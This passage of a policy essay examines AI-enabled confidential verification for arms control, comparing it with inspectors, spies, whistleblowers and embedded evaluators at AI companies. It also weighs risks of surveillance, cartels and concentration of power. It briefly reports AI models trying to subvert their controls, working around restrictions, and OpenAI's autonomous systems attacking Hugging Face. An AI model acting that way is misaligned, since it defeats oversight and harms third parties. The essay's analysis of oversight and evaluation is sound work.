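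Coe and Vaynman's most useful evidence comes from pairs of negotiations between the same rivals. An early American and Soviet attempt to freeze strategic weapons failed, but the later SALT I talks succeeded once each side could monitor the other better from outside. The INF Treaty took two rounds of negotiation and became possible when both sides came to see inspections as less dangerous, though the Soviet Union had also changed leaders between the rounds. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which they could count through espionage, but not armies or air forces, which would have required inspectors.

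The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Exposure did not cause all of that spending, and a handful of cases can't show how often it was the main obstacle to agreement. The model also assumes that monitoring can miss cheating but never raises false alarms, which matter when the analyst is an AI. If a false alarm could deprive an honest host of its reward, the deal would be worth less to the host from the start.

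### When one side does not want a deal

Critics reply that most agreements fail because at least one party doesn't want them. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* grants that sharing proof without helping spies is a real technical problem, but argues that both sides must first be open to a deal in principle, and that they do not seem to be today. Trachtenberg's *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025) goes further, arguing that no meaningful arms control is possible because the United States wants to preserve the existing order while Russia and China want to overturn it.

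Coe and Vaynman's answer to Trachtenberg is that if monitoring would expose cheating at once, a state does not need to trust its rival or share its aims to reach an agreement, because both states avoid the cost of an arms race. They also think domestic hawks block agreements largely because the available inspections are too weak to satisfy them. War on the Rocks adds that states have reached arms control agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones.

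However, that answer relies on the model's assumption that both states know what an arms race would cost and how it would probably end. Two governments that each expect to win a race in AI may see little to gain from stopping it, whatever the inspections reveal. Acceptable inspections also don't guarantee that a treaty will last. New START expired even though the two sides had agreed on detailed inspection procedures.

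The risk of revealing secrets to inspectors convincingly explains some failures to reach agreement, but not others. Negotiators could tell them apart by asking a reluctant government what it would sign if inspections revealed only whether it was complying. If it would still sign nothing, confidential verification won't help.

### Inspectors, spies and whistleblowers

On-site analysis also has to do better than the methods states already use. Human inspectors are good at noticing things that nobody thought to ask about, but they remember what they see. Harack contrasts them with computer code, which can keep and transmit only what the task requires, and which all sides can inspect down to the byte. This description fits the fixed programs on the server but not the AI analyst, because both sides can read every byte of a model and still not know how it will behave.

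National intelligence doesn't require the host's permission, and it works well for large objects such as warships. It is much less useful for computing, because the same chips can run both forbidden and permitted programs. Iraq shows what can happen when intelligence has to replace access. Coe and Vaynman recount that American agencies concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002, almost entirely by presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. Iraq had hidden its programmes so well that a lack of evidence did not reassure them.

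Whistleblowers can reveal things that satellites and servers would miss, such as an undeclared hall, but nobody can control when they come forward. Outsiders learned of hidden parts of Iraq's nuclear programme and most of its biological weapons programme only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected following a family quarrel.

A server in the computing hall would take over the part of an inspection that reveals the most, which is reading the code and logs. Spies and whistleblowers would still have to look for other halls. If a government spent less on that search because the server reported no violations, cheating on the agreement could become easier.

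### Trusted outsiders inside AI companies

Another option is to let a few trusted people see the secrets and publish only their conclusions. Two leading AI companies began trying this in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a reason similar to the one for using a secure server. The company wants to be accountable for its safety decisions, but some of the relevant information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. It therefore gave a team from METR access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment.

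METR publishes the results, and Anthropic cannot veto them, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). METR's review of Anthropic's own account of its risks, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was done under earlier terms that would have let Anthropic block the whole review, though Anthropic removed nothing.

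METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe which important evidence was missing.

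OpenAI signed agreements in November with four organisations, which its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether AI models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception.

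*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms for publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from talking to staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

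| Arrangement | What the outsiders see | Who may publish | Who may redact |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report | The company's internal report only | METR, unless Anthropic vetoed it | Anthropic, any part |
| METR at Anthropic since October 2026 | Access similar to an employee's | METR, with no veto | Anthropic, non-public information; METR may disclose that it did so |
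| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Agreed models, records and staff | Apollo, in two reports | OpenAI may request it for confidential information; Apollo may explain the effect |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | Goodfire, though its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI, confidential information |

Critics say that OpenAI's arrangement is much narrower than its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She says conversations matter because employees tell outsiders what they are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work,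 that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), by early December Apollo had said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and Nightingale researchers had warned that the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

Von Arx's point is also an argument against replacing people with a sealed server. An AI analyst with a fixed compliance question has no colleagues to tell it that the question is wrong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives an example. OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The cause arose long before the models were finished, so outsiders who tested only the finished models could not have found it.

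On the other hand, people who depend on a company for access may hesitate to offend it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers an earlier exercise with four companies, acknowledges that METR's need for good relations with them influenced the process. On-site AI analysis would avoid this pressure because the system does not depend on the company's goodwill for future work.

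For a commercial AI company, embedded experts are probably the better choice today. They can follow unexpected leads, and the company can protect most of its secrets with contracts and redactions. METR's November assessment also shows that a trusted body can influence people without showing them its evidence. NPR reports that the assessment led to calls for new regulation. Embedded experts are hardly an option for the computing hall, because no government would give six of its rival's experts an employee's access to its weapons code, and it could not sue them if they talked.

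It would be worth giving the server METR's right to tell readers that evidence is missing and whether the conclusions depend on it. The server's weekly answer from the hall currently gives no such warning. Adding "consistent, on incomplete records" to the permitted answers would provide one while revealing only a fraction of a bit more information.

### Whether rivals would accept the system

After some thirty years of work on information barriers, no treaty has used one on a warhead. One explanation is that no treaty needed one, since the superpowers limited missiles and bombers, which they could count by other means. But Coe and Vaynman find that the superpowers mostly chose to limit weapons they could monitor from outside, because inspections seemed too dangerous. They might have chosen differently if they had had an acceptable way to inspect warheads, so the explanation is partly circular.

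The other explanation is distrust of the devices, and there is good evidence for it. The Russian visitors who suspected they had seen only a light and a battery were technically skilled. With an AI analyst, the same officials would have to trust something far more complicated.

The restricted instruments that entered regular use did so after the agreements they help verify. Inspectors began using the blinded chemical analyser at Schedule 2 plants nine years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a partial exception, because its text provided for on-line enrichment measurement, though the monitor arrived the following January. This history suggests that such technology does more to help governments carry out an agreement than to make them want one.

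The two governments that would matter most have started to talk about AI. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

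None of this is yet specific enough to check for compliance. A server in a computing hall would also be poorly suited to verifying a rule about human involvement in military decisions, because officers make those decisions elsewhere. The technology would be much better suited to verifying a limit on the size of training runs, but the two governments have not announced one.

Official interest in verification technology has so far focused on companies. The British and Singaporean AI institutes have taken part in confidential tests of AI models, and NIST has arranged to use similar software. Anthropic also mentions the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. These steps give officials experience with the tools, but companies that sign such a pledge are in a different situation from a state that fears an attack.

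Governments may find it easiest to begin with commercial data centres. Harack suggests that a state could use verification to show that its civilian computing is not doing military work. Coe and Vaynman's theory supports starting there, since civilian firms' sites usually hold fewer military secrets. It also implies that on-site AI analysis would add the least at those sites, because human inspectors would expose less there too. The system could make the most difference in a hall that runs weapons simulations, but a host would be slowest to accept it there.

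### Surveillance, power and collusion

A system that can search a hostile state's files without revealing them could also search everyone else's. Human investigators are expensive, which limits how many people a government can watch, and AI analysts remove much of that cost. If the law forbids criticism of the ruler, the system would expose critics even while it kept everyone else's messages private. The ruler could still defend it by pointing out that no official ever reads citizens' messages and that a sealed machine reports only the names of people who break the law.

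Drexler proposes restricting the questions as well as the answers, and requiring several parties to consent to some of them. These controls are sensible between rivals, since each has a reason to refuse the other's improper requests. They are much weaker inside a state where one person appoints everyone whose consent is required.

Confidential verification could also make collusion easier. Companies that secretly agree to keep prices high often fail to sustain the agreement because each suspects the others of giving discounts. A sealed server that read all their invoices and reported each week that they were consistent with the agreement would remove that suspicion without showing any company the others' accounts. People plotting a coup could use a similar machine to check that their partners were keeping their promises.

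The designers of the jointly contracted AI auditor accept that price-fixing, crime rings and coup plots are real risks. They still expect careful development of some versions to do more good than harm, because they think the benefits are very large, other people will build the technology anyway, and better coordination would help the rest of society resist such abuses. The claim that others will build it anyway is a reason to work on safeguards early, but it does not show that the benefits outweigh the harms, and the designers say that question is open.

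The two sides of an arms control agreement protect each other because neither trusts the other, but a cartel's members share an interest against their customers, who hold no key. Secrecy about the host's data is therefore easier to justify than secrecy about the agreement. A law could require parties to register every verification system and publish its compliance question. Treaty partners could usually accept this, but a cartel could not. The law would be much harder to enforce against people who secretly build their own server.

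A few governments that controlled the AI chips, the approved models and the inspection body could also use verification to keep all other states behind. If the system could switch chips off, whoever controlled it could disable a rival's economy. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues say that their methods need safeguards against abuse and the concentration of power. Their proposal to keep sensors off the internet would help, because a device that can only measure is less dangerous than one that can receive commands.

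The benefits probably outweigh these dangers when the system checks a single hall to answer a published question about training runs. The case is far weaker for a general system that can answer any question about any organisation, even though it would use much of the same hardware and software.

### How ready its supporters think it is

Supporters are cautious about whether AI is ready for this role. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that AI-enabled verification was under-explored and would depend on favourable progress in both AI capability and AI safety. Capability has since advanced very quickly, but safety has not kept up, as the models that worked around restrictions in 2026 show. This gap matters because a very capable but unreliable analyst is arguably a worse intermediary than a mediocre one.

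The proposal for a jointly contracted auditor describes six tools for helping people coordinate, ordered roughly by how achievable they are with present technology, and puts confidential monitoring last. It says the most useful versions may need very high reliability. It suggests starting with legal and financial audits, or with checks that a company's suppliers behave ethically, where a mistake could make somebody lose a lawsuit or a contract but would not start an arms race. It also suggests building a prototype that tries to tell whether its surroundings are real or counterfeit, a task close to what an analyst in a hostile state's building would face.

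Baker and colleagues note that developers have not yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies in their plan. Harack thinks that companies, AI users and leading states could begin now with existing tools, and that a more complete system would need a few years of research, engineering and policymaking. The history of warhead barriers gives reason for caution about such forecasts, since the Trilateral Initiative's device was not demonstrated until 2009, when there was no longer a treaty for it to verify. But a state that waited for a treaty before starting the engineering would risk having an agreement in force and nothing ready to verify it.
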